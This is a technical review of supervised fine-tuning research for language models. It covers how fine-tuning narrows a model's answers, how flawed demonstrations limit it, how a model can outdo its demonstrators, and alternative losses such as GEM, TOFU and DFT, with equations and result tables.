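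The decline doesn't appear in every setting. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on long reasoning and tested it on competition problems, pass@k improved more slowly towards the end but didn't fall, though the test had only 30 problems. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) provide a partial counterexample, since they measured a higher pass@16 after SFT than before. But they compared only the start and end of SFT, so pass@16 could still have peaked and declined in between. Wang and colleagues (2026) had mixed pass@16 results.

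*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes the finding more directly. It reports no consistent loss of variety. In its results, pass@k usually rose along with pass@1 and fell only where pass@1 also fell. But the models it compared were trained with RL, so the results don't test the claim about SFT.

### Sources, repetition or the loss

The loss pushes the model towards the demonstrated answer in all of these experiments, but it can't be the whole cause of the narrowing. SFT with the same kind of loss narrowed the Think model's range of answers, then widened it again when the data came from more sources. Likelihood fitting should widen the range when the data are more varied than the model's own answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko's criticism of the loss is compatible with this, because it concerns datasets that show only a few answers.

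The evidence is cleanest for repetition, because Dang and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same run, with the same data and loss. But each further pass also added training steps, and they didn't compare ten passes over 30,000 examples with one pass over 300,000. Ren and colleagues did separate the effects of repetition and extra steps by fixing the number of steps, but they measured accuracy rather than variety.

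The number of sources is the least certain of the three. Answers from two teachers may well be more alike than answers from a dozen, but no experiment here varied the number of teachers while keeping the prompts, starting model and answer format the same. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data's composition to future work.

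## How far does the quality of the demonstrations limit the model?

A model that reproduces the full range of its demonstrator's answers also reproduces the mistakes. Likelihood fitting treats a faulty demonstration like any other, so a model that fits the data perfectly makes each mistake as often as the demonstrator does. If 20% of the demonstrations contain an error, 20% of that model's sampled answers will too. The guarantee of Joshi and colleagues is similarly limited. When the demonstrator sometimes errs, it ensures only accuracy close to the demonstrator's own.

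Pooling several demonstrators doesn't remove the limit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ demonstrators who all answer the same questions equally often. A perfect fit is then the average $\bar f$ of their policies $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Expected reward $R$ is linear in the policy, so

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The fine-tuned model does as well as the average demonstrator. It can outperform the best demonstrator only if someone changes how answers are sampled from it.

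### Taking the most probable answer

Always giving the most probable answer can produce more or fewer errors than sampling, depending on how the mistakes are spread. In every row of this made-up table, 20% of the demonstrations are wrong, the model fits them perfectly, and each answer counts as a single choice.

| Demonstrations | Errors at temperature 1 | Errors at temperature 0.5 | Errors with the most probable answer |
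|---|---|---|---|
| On every prompt, one correct answer (80%) and four different mistakes (5% each) | 20% | 1.5% | 0% |
| On one prompt in five, always the same mistake; no mistakes elsewhere | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On every prompt, five correct answers (16% each) and one mistake (20%) | 20% | 24% | 100% |

Sampling from the model at a low temperature works like taking a majority vote among the demonstrators. The model can outperform every demonstrator when they make different mistakes, but it repeats a mistake they all make.

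The last row shows a danger, especially for prompts with many valid answers. The demonstrators are right 80% of the time, but their correct answers are divided among five methods, so the mistake is the most common single answer and gets chosen. On a mathematics problem, a majority vote on the final number avoids this, because all five correct methods give the same number. Essays are much harder to group this way. A real language model also chooses token by token, so the outcome depends on where the answers diverge.

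### Chess games by weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested the voting idea on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths.

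The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most probable continuation. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate positions from 100 games played by the first model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally make different blunders, so voting among their moves helps most in positions where blunders are likely.

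They suggest that the third model failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the moves did vary less in the datasets with higher-rated players, but three datasets are weak evidence. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a view of the board, couldn't do much better than 1500 on any data. That would also fit the results, since two models stopped at about 1500 and the third got no further.

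In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more control over the errors because they built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each believed a different mixture of true and false ones. GPT-2, fine-tuned on text from 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token. A correct answer that only 20% of experts give can still be the most common one if the false beliefs are spread over enough alternatives. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

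### Shared misconceptions and missing skills

Real people often hold the same misconceptions, and a vote can't remove those. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than any of its sources if people write more about the subjects they know.

Suppose a cryptographer and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. Over an even mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If they write equally often about both fields, a model that matches their answers also scores 70%. If each instead writes 90% of the demonstrations in their own field and 10% of those in the other's, the model scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ in both fields at the same sampling temperature. Zhang and colleagues' limit doesn't apply in this second case because the demonstrators don't answer the same questions equally often.

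In the simulations, a model trained on the writing of experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could reach near-perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. People probably write about what they know more often on the open web than in a fine-tuning project, where annotators may have to answer whichever prompts are in their queue.

Questions that none of a model's sources could answer are harder for it. For example, a question might ask for the mayor of a person's birthplace when one simulated expert knows where the person was born and another knows that town's mayor. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts, plus 80,000 combined facts that individual experts already knew. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that required knowledge from two experts, compared with 20% for guessing from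 simple associations. Rewording the separate facts in varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it above 60%. The researchers acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover discovering skills that no expert has even in part.

Knowledge from pretraining can also make up for a demonstrator's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student with 60% accuracy, trained on the answers of a teacher with 70%, could reach 75% because the two models have different knowledge. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of questions, which leaves room for the student to surpass the teacher. There is no such room if the student's knowledge is a subset of the teacher's.

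### Errors in long answers

One early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer, so a small error rate per token does far more harm when the answer is long. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only a noisy version of a good expert but is meant to match the good expert. At each token, the noisy expert follows the good expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws from a noise distribution.

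Fitting this data brings the learner close to the noisy expert. To get close to the good expert as well, the learner needs a number of demonstrations that, in the worst case, grows roughly in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $H$ is the length of the answer. For 1% noise and 1,000 tokens, that factor is about 23,000. The result holds even if the learner knows exactly what the noise looks like.

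They illustrated this with a small model trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out its intermediate results. The expert had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. At that rate, only about 1% of demonstrations are still error-free after 20 tokens, so most of the later text is useless for training. The model learned nothing from SFT, even with more than a million demonstrations. The 20% here is an error rate per token, whereas in the earlier example four demonstrations in five were entirely correct.

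The same noisy expert could still teach the task perfectly when the researchers had the student write its own answers, always choosing its most probable token, and asked the expert at each point which token it would write next. The expert was then usually right, because the student's text so far contained fewer errors than the expert's own would have. How much a flawed demonstrator limits a model therefore depends partly on whether the developer can query it on the student's partial answers or has only the demonstrator's finished answers.

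### Imitating a stronger model

Developers now often use a stronger model to write the demonstrations, a practice called distillation. In an early and influential study of it, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. On more targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style, which impressed the raters, but not its factual accuracy.

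Later distillation has transferred much more than style, at least in mathematics. In *The Signal Is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) fine-tuned models on long worked solutions to only 817 problems, written by three stronger reasoning models. With one correct solution chosen at random for each problem, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.5% to 65.1%. They also cite DeepSeek's report that, on reasoning benchmarks, its distilled 7-billion-parameter model surpassed 32-billion-parameter models trained with RL.

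The two findings are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for gains on tasks that the data cover well, and the later demonstrations cover mathematics in detail, with intermediate steps. The later base models were also stronger. The 7-billion-parameter model trained by Just and colleagues gained only about 5 points on the same kind of data, while the larger model gained 21, so the student's existing ability still determined much of what it could learn from the teacher.

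### Facts the model does not know

A correct demonstration can still teach a bad habit if it relies on knowledge the model lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by whether the model could already answer them, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

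One explanation is that demonstrations stating facts unfamiliar to the model teach it a general habit of making claims it has no basis for.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. Abreu and colleagues' models learned fictional facts to near-perfect accuracy, but from millions of paragraphs that repeated each fact many times. The researchers scored only the fictional facts, so their results don't show whether the models became less reliable about real ones.

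### Choosing among correct answers

A developer with several correct answers to the same question has to choose which to train on, and the strongest teacher model's answer may not be the best choice. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer the same mathematics questions and kept only the questions that all nine got right. Students trained on the stronger teachers' answers were not consistently better. This is good evidence that correct answers aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that developers should avoid strong teachers, because keeping only the questions that every teacher could solve removed the hard ones, where a strong teacher has the most to add.

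Another approach is to choose the answer that comes most naturally to the student. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* recommends the one to which the student already gives the highest average log-probability per token. Just and colleagues found that this worked when all the candidates came from one teacher. They divided correct solutions into thirds by this measure and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 35.3% beforehand, on each third:

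| Teacher | Least natural third | Middle third | Most natural third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 29.2% | 33.8% | 36.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 32.0% | 34.9% | 38.2% |

Only the most natural solutions improved the model. All the others made it worse, although every final answer was correct.

The same rule failed across three teachers, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Qwen3-32B's solutions had the highest average log-probability but produced the worst students. Just and colleagues attribute this to repetition. In one solution, the student gave the last digit of the answer (177) a probability of 16% when it first appeared, 90% when the solution checked the result and 99.99% when it stated the answer again. A long, repetitive solution therefore gets a high average log-probability even if the student gives the reasoning steps a low probability.

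Their alternative splits a solution into $p$ steps, $s_1, \dots, s_p$, and scores each step given only the prompt $x$ and the $k$ steps before it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|} \log \pi_\theta\left(s_i^t \mid x,\, s_{i-k}, \dots, s_{i-1},\, s_i^{<t}\right)$$

where $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in a step and $s_i^t$ is its $t$-th token. Each step counts equally, and a step can't score well just by repeating something from much earlier. Choosing one solution per problem from the three teachers gave these average scores:

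| Student | Before training | Random choice | Highest whole-answer score | Highest step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 40.7% | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.5% | 65.1% | 63.2% | 72.6% |

The gain for the larger model is substantial, but some of the benchmarks are small (AIME 2025 has 30 problems). Training on all the solutions from QwQ-32B alone gave 71.9%, so most of the benefit came from picking the right teacher. Just and colleagues also warn that their score can't detect when a later step follows correctly from an early mistake.

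Hu and colleagues instead estimate how large a change an answer would force on the student. Their score is

$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of its normalised internal vectors over the answer tokens and the question tokens, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The score is high when the student gives the answer low probability and the answer's tokens have similar internal vectors, because many small corrections then add up to a large one. For each question, the method sorts correct answers from up to 30 teachers by this score and picks one at random from the lowest-scoring fifth. It repeats this selection as the student changes.

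This method gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an average score of 60.3 on six tests, compared with 56.8 for the best rival method. The comparison does not include the model's scores before training. After training with several of the rival methods, the model scored about 20% on GSM8K, which is so low for this model that the training had almost certainly damaged it. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from damaging the model less.

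Some evidence suggests that demonstrations that are easier to imitate don't always produce better students. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares four teachers that demonstrated command-line tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's demonstrations were the hardest to imitate, with a training loss of 0.183 compared with 0.063 to 0.070 for the other three, but they produced the best students. Just and colleagues similarly found that the data with the lower training loss led to worse results. A low loss may mean that the student can follow the reasoning, or only that it has little left to learn from the text.

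The best answer for a reader may be a poor one to train on. An expert may prefer a proof that says "by symmetry" to one that includes a page of tedious algebra. A model that can't recognize the symmetry would learn more from the algebra. From the shorter proof, it learns only to write the phrase, and may then write it where no symmetry exists.

### Filtering errors and keeping rare answers

Removing faulty demonstrations lowers the error rate that the model learns, but a filter can also remove valid answers. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 list-reversal programs contains 700 slices, 180 uses of `reversed`, 20 loops and 100 faulty programs. A filter that runs each program removes only the 100 faulty ones. A stricter filter also asks a grader whether each program looks like good Python, and rejects 14 slices, 18 uses of `reversed` and 15 loops. Both filters leave only correct programs, but the stricter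 one reduces the share of loops from 2.2% to 0.6%.

Selection by fit has a similar bias, since methods that the student rarely uses tend to be scored as a poor fit. Hu and colleagues found that always taking the answer with the lowest score gave worse results than choosing at random from the lowest fifth. They attribute this to noise in the scores, but the random choice also gives the student more varied answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

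Removing errors from the demonstrations can also remove some variety, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how people will use the model. If the errors are scattered and users want one answer, sampling at a low temperature already suppresses most of them. It suppresses rare valid answers equally well, so users who want variety have to sample at a higher temperature, where any error left in the data can reappear. These users benefit most from careful filtering, but they also lose the most if the filter rejects unusual answers.

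Few experiments vary quality and coverage separately, but Zhou and colleagues came close with 7-billion-parameter models. With 2,000 Stack Exchange demonstrations in each case, filtering for quality raised the average rating of the model's answers by about half a point on a six-point scale. Training on the unfiltered demonstrations also gave slightly worse results than training on wikiHow, which has good answers but prompts that are nearly all alike. In that comparison, varied prompts didn't make up for careless answers.

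Abreu and colleagues varied the number of experts and their accuracy independently, while keeping the amount of text fixed, and found that enough independent experts could make up for very low accuracy. But their questions were factual and usually had a single right answer. Hou and colleagues' result is also evidence against strict filtering, since adding incorrect attempts to their data improved SFT, but those attempts also added more text and more methods. None of these experiments held the error rate fixed while changing the number of valid methods shown for each prompt. A developer would need that comparison to decide how many loops to give up for a cleaner dataset.

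## Can a different loss protect answers that were not shown?

Changing the loss takes less work than rewriting a dataset because it needs no new demonstrations. Several groups have proposed replacements for likelihood fitting, most of which aim to keep more of the variety in a model's outputs.

The replacement losses cannot separate valid from invalid answers among those the demonstrations leave out because, like the ordinary SFT loss, they depend only on the demonstration and the model's probabilities.

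A loss can control how much of the base model's distribution survives fine-tuning. Keeping more of it helps valid alternatives wherever the base model already preferred them to mistakes, but it also keeps the mistakes that the base model preferred.

### Taking less from the other answers

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe an ordinary SFT step as a transfer of logit to the demonstrated token. They object that the transfer takes from every other token, so the demonstration "I like coffee" lowers the logit of "tea", and that it continues until the other tokens have none left.

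Their first remedy takes probability only from the model's most probable token and stops once the demonstrated token is the most probable. In the earlier four-answer example, the demonstrated answer A is already the most probable, so the model wouldn't change. Always choosing the most probable answer would give A, and the valid alternative B would keep its 30% probability.

The method they use in practice, Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), is a softer version of this. For a demonstrated token $a$, its loss is

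$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\log \pi_a + \sum_j \pi^{\beta}_j \log \pi_j$$

where $\pi^\beta$ is the model's own distribution at temperature $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. Training treats $\pi^\beta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The second term takes probability mainly from the likeliest tokens, because a temperature below one exaggerates their lead. As $\beta$ approaches 0 the method approaches the first remedy, and at $\beta = 1$ it has the same gradient as ordinary SFT.

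Li, Chen and colleagues derived this loss from a game between the model and a second player that chooses which tokens should pay. Klypa and Cherednichenko proved in 2026 that it has a simpler description. The first term contributes $\pi_j$ to the derivative for each logit $z_j$, minus 1 if $j$ is the demonstrated token. The second contributes $\pi^\beta_j - \pi_j$. The two $\pi_j$ terms cancel, which leaves

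$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \pi^\beta_j - 1 & \text{if } j = a \\ \pi^\beta_j & \text{if } j \neq a \end{cases}$$

This is also the gradient of $-\beta \log \pi^\beta_a$, which is $\beta$ times the ordinary loss at temperature $\beta$. GEM therefore fits a sharpened copy of the model to the demonstrations, and the model sampled at temperature 1 is flatter than that copy.

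The demonstrator writes the slice 70% of the time, `reversed` 20% and the loop 10%. A model trained using GEM with $\beta = 0.7$ and unlimited demonstrations would write them about 60, 25 and 15% of the time. If the only demonstration is a slice, however, GEM's loss is lowest when the slice has a probability of one, as is ordinary SFT's.

With one demonstration per prompt, then, GEM's benefit comes from stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum. When A has 90% of the probability and the other answers have 5, 3 and 2%, a step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.10 under ordinary SFT but by less than 0.03 under GEM. The two methods differ little early in training. From the original starting point, one step leaves B with a probability of 0.189 under GEM and 0.184 under ordinary SFT. The wrong answer W also keeps more probability under GEM, 0.080 compared with 0.075.

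The equivalence also suggests an obvious alternative to GEM: ordinary SFT followed by sampling at a temperature of $1/\beta$, or about 1.43. The two methods would give the same distribution if both reached the minimum of their training losses. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real runs don't reach it, so GEM can end up with different parameters than SFT.

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with GEM ($\beta = 0.7$) and with ordinary SFT. On the HumanEval programming problems, the GEM model solved 32.6% on a single try and the SFT model solved 32.7%. With 100 tries, the GEM model solved 82.5% and the SFT model 75.5%. A solution counts only if the program passes tests, so some of the variety that GEM kept was in correct solutions that ordinary SFT had made rare. The GEM model also forgot less, with its average score on six general tests falling by 0.3 points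 during fine-tuning, compared with 1.5 for the SFT model.

### Adding weight to unlikely demonstrations

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety to two causes. Fine-tuning erases some of what the model learned in pretraining, and it neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data itself. They treat GEM as a remedy for the forgetting. For the neglect they borrow focal loss, which computer-vision researchers developed for datasets with many easy examples and few hard ones. If $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token, focal loss is $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, and its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

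$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is about 1.26 at $p = 0.05$, 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$. Training therefore gives the most weight to demonstrated tokens that have low probability under the model, and almost none to those the model has already learned.

Their Tempered Focal (TOFU) loss combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}} = -\,g(p)\,\beta \log \pi^\beta_a$$

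Training treats $g(p)$ as a constant, so $g(p)$ only scales GEM's gradient. It is calculated from the model's ordinary probabilities because the sharpened ones would give the least likely tokens too much weight.

They fine-tuned six general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and separately on UltraFeedback. Each model then wrote ten endings to each of 100 short stories and ten answers to each of 129 short requests. Self-BLEU measured how much the ten texts overlapped in words and phrases, so a lower value means more variety. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated their quality from 0 to 5. These are averages over the six models after training on Alpaca:

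| Loss | Stories, overlap | Stories, quality | Requests, overlap | Requests, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

For every model, TOFU had the least overlap of any loss that kept quality close to that of ordinary SFT. λ-PR, an earlier loss for trading quality against variety, also had low overlap, but many of its answers were barely usable, so low overlap means little by itself. All the models sampled at temperature 1, so the table doesn't show how ordinary SFT would have done at a higher temperature.

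TOFU's loss of quality looks small after training on Alpaca but is harder to dismiss after training on UltraFeedback. On the NoveltyBench prompts that people chose because they allow many good answers, TOFU gave more distinct answers than ordinary SFT for all six models, but its usefulness score was lower for all six, averaging 2.38 compared with 2.65 on a scale of 1 to 10. Klypa and Cherednichenko consider the scores comparable because they vary so much between prompts, but a drop in all six models still suggests a small real loss.

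The extra variety can include failed answers, as the paper's sample of jokes shows. After ordinary SFT, seven of ten jokes from a Mistral model were versions of the same two, one about atoms and one about a chicken at a séance. The TOFU jokes were nearly all different, but several weren't recognisable as jokes, such as one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

On mathematics, TOFU helped models solve a wider range of problems, but less reliably. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained three specialised models on 100,000 worked solutions and tested each on three benchmarks. Compared with ordinary SFT, TOFU raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries in all nine cases, for instance from 30.9% to 38.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the natural sciences. The average success rate of a single try fell in eight of the nine, in one case from 60% to 47%. These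 comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the sampling temperature also differed. It was 0.3 for the TOFU and GEM models, whose results were unstable at 1, and 1 for the models trained with ordinary SFT.

Factual accuracy hardly changed. After training on Alpaca, models averaged 69.8% on the science questions in ARC and 56.8% on the broader MMLU with TOFU, against 69.7% and 57.1% with ordinary SFT. But the models gave only their most probable answer on these tests, so the scores don't show whether sampled answers contained more false statements. The researchers had also chosen TOFU's settings partly by its accuracy on ARC.

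The paper's summary states that TOFU didn't make guarded models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but its results are less favourable. On Malicious Instruct, a set of 100 such requests, Qwen-3-8B complied 56.8% of the time after TOFU and 54.4% after ordinary SFT, while Phi-4 complied 52.4% and 49.3% of the time. GEM raised both models' rates by more than 7 points. On a second test, HarmBench, TOFU lowered Qwen's rate and raised Phi's by similar amounts. TOFU's increases are small enough to be noise, but GEM's are harder to explain that way. A loss that preserves alternatives to the demonstrated answer can also preserve compliance as an alternative to refusal.

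### Encouraging variety only at some tokens

Chen and colleagues object that GEM does not account for how much choice each position allows. A solution for the area of a 5 by 3 rectangle can begin in many ways, but after "5 × 3 =" only 15 is correct.

SED-SFT adds up the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens at each position. At the roughly 30% of positions where this sum is lowest, it adds a penalty of $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token. The loss is unchanged at the other positions.

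The penalty alone would push that probability towards one half. At the weight that Chen and colleagues use, though, the ordinary loss always outweighs it. Together they raise the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to

$$(1-p)^2(1+2p)$$

where ordinary SFT has $1-p$. At $p = 0.9$ the push falls from 0.10 to 0.028, and at $p = 0.5$ it doesn't change. SED-SFT therefore has much the same effect as GEM, a weaker push near certainty, but only at selected positions.

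In the comparison described earlier, SED-SFT beat ordinary SFT by about two points on Llama-3.2-3B, but only after RL. Selecting positions seems to matter, because applying the same penalty at every position gave 35.1%, slightly below ordinary SFT's 35.7%. The gain also depends on how many positions are left out. Leaving out 70% gave 37.7%, while leaving out 50% or 80% gave 35.7%, the same as ordinary SFT. Because the gain is so sensitive to this setting, some of it could be luck.

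The selection rule also measures only the model's uncertainty, which, as Wang and colleagues found, doesn't always mean that there are several valid options.

### Following the model where it disagrees

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) weakens the push at the opposite end, where the demonstrated token is unlikely. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at it by comparing SFT with RL. The RL gradient averages over the model's own samples and weights each by its reward. They rewrite the SFT gradient in the same form:

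$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction acts as an implicit reward. It is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one, $y^\star$, where it equals one divided by the model's probability of that answer. A demonstration with a probability of 0.4 has a reward of 2.5, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a reward of 100. Wu and colleagues blame the large rewards on improbable demonstrations for unstable training and poor generalisation.

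The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that the large reward for unlikely answers does harm, so the case for DFT has to rest on experiments. An answer with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 100 but would turn up in only one sample out of a hundred, so the two factors cancel. The gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.99, which can never exceed 1 for any answer.

DFT cancels the implicit reward by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability:

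$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \text{sg}\!\left[\pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})\right] \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

where sg means that training treats the bracketed probability as a constant. In the four-answer example, A's probability is 0.4, so every logit change is 0.4 times as large as before. One step of size 1 gives A, B, C and W probabilities of about 0.482, 0.252, 0.175 and 0.091. All three undemonstrated answers keep more than under ordinary SFT, including the wrong one.

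On a single choice like this, DFT only slows learning. Its main effect is to change how much one token counts relative to another. The table shows how much one step of size 1 raises the demonstrated token's logit when there is only one other token, using each method's published settings.

| Loss | Demonstrated token at 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
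| GEM | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| TOFU | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.0002 |
| SED-SFT, at selected positions | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

GEM, TOFU and SED-SFT raise the probability of demonstrated tokens that the model considers unlikely, then weaken the training signal as those tokens become likely. DFT instead gives very little weight to unlikely tokens and keeps reinforcing the ones that already have high probability.

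This makes DFT a poor way to protect variety. Its gradient equals that of $-p$, so it maximises the average probability of the demonstrated tokens. If we treat each program as one choice, and the demonstrator writes the slice 70% of the time, the policy that maximises this average always writes the slice. Chen and colleagues also found less variety after DFT. A Llama model's solutions to competition problems had a Self-BLEU of 51, compared with 43 after ordinary SFT and 36 after SED-SFT. DFT scored higher than ordinary SFT before RL (25.4% against 22.3%) but much lower after RL (31.0% against 35.7%).

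DFT improved single answers to mathematics problems much more than ordinary SFT did. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. They sampled at temperature 1, where a model that concentrates its probability makes fewer mistakes, so ordinary SFT might have closed some of the gap at a lower temperature.

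### How much the base model already knows

DFT's advantage disappears when the model lacks the knowledge in the demonstrations. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied this reversal systematically. They used a family of losses,

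$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which approaches ordinary SFT as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and has the same gradient as DFT at $\alpha = 1$. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives unlikely tokens less influence. As a rough measure of prior knowledge, they took the average probability that a model gave to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. The "character drawings" in the table are puzzles built from words in large letters made of keyboard characters.

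| Training task | Average probability before | Model | Ordinary SFT | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Character drawings | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 0.0% |

The pattern also appeared when the data stayed fixed and the model varied. In general instruction tuning with Qwen2.5, a judge preferred the answers from ordinary SFT at 3 billion parameters and those from the $\alpha = 1$ loss at 14 billion. A theorem gives conditions for the same reversal, but it covers only the first instant of training and assumes that the weak model assigns equal probability to every token.

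In mathematics, a small share of tokens caused most of the damage from ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to 38.2%, slightly above its result with the $\alpha = 1$ loss, when training kept the ordinary loss but skipped demonstrated tokens with a probability below 0.2. For a smaller model, the least likely tenth of tokens caused most of the damage. This fits Just and colleagues' finding that correct solutions can make a student model worse if they are unnatural to it. At some of the skipped tokens, the demonstrator presumably chose one valid continuation and the model would have chosen another.

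These experiments measured accuracy rather than variety, and the two goals call for opposite changes to the loss. Li, Qiu and colleagues got their best results in mathematics by removing the influence of unlikely tokens. They note that focal loss gives these tokens even more influence than ordinary SFT does. TOFU includes that feature to preserve variety.

### Mistakes that the loss preserves

An unlikely demonstration may differ needlessly from a good answer, or it may be the correction the model needs. In the earlier case, A starts at 0.01 and B at 0.69. One ordinary step cuts B to 0.55, but a DFT step leaves it at 0.69. This prevents a pointless loss of probability if B is a valid answer in the model's own words, but it leaves the error in place if B is a popular misconception.

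Researchers have found that DFT and its relatives can make a model worse at a task, not just slower to learn it. On Natural Questions, the model scored lower after training than before. On the character drawings, the similarity between its answers and the correct ones fell from 44.9 to 10.2 out of 100, while ordinary SFT raised it to 82.5. GEM, TOFU and SED-SFT shouldn't have this particular problem, since they push on unlikely demonstrations at least as hard as ordinary SFT does.

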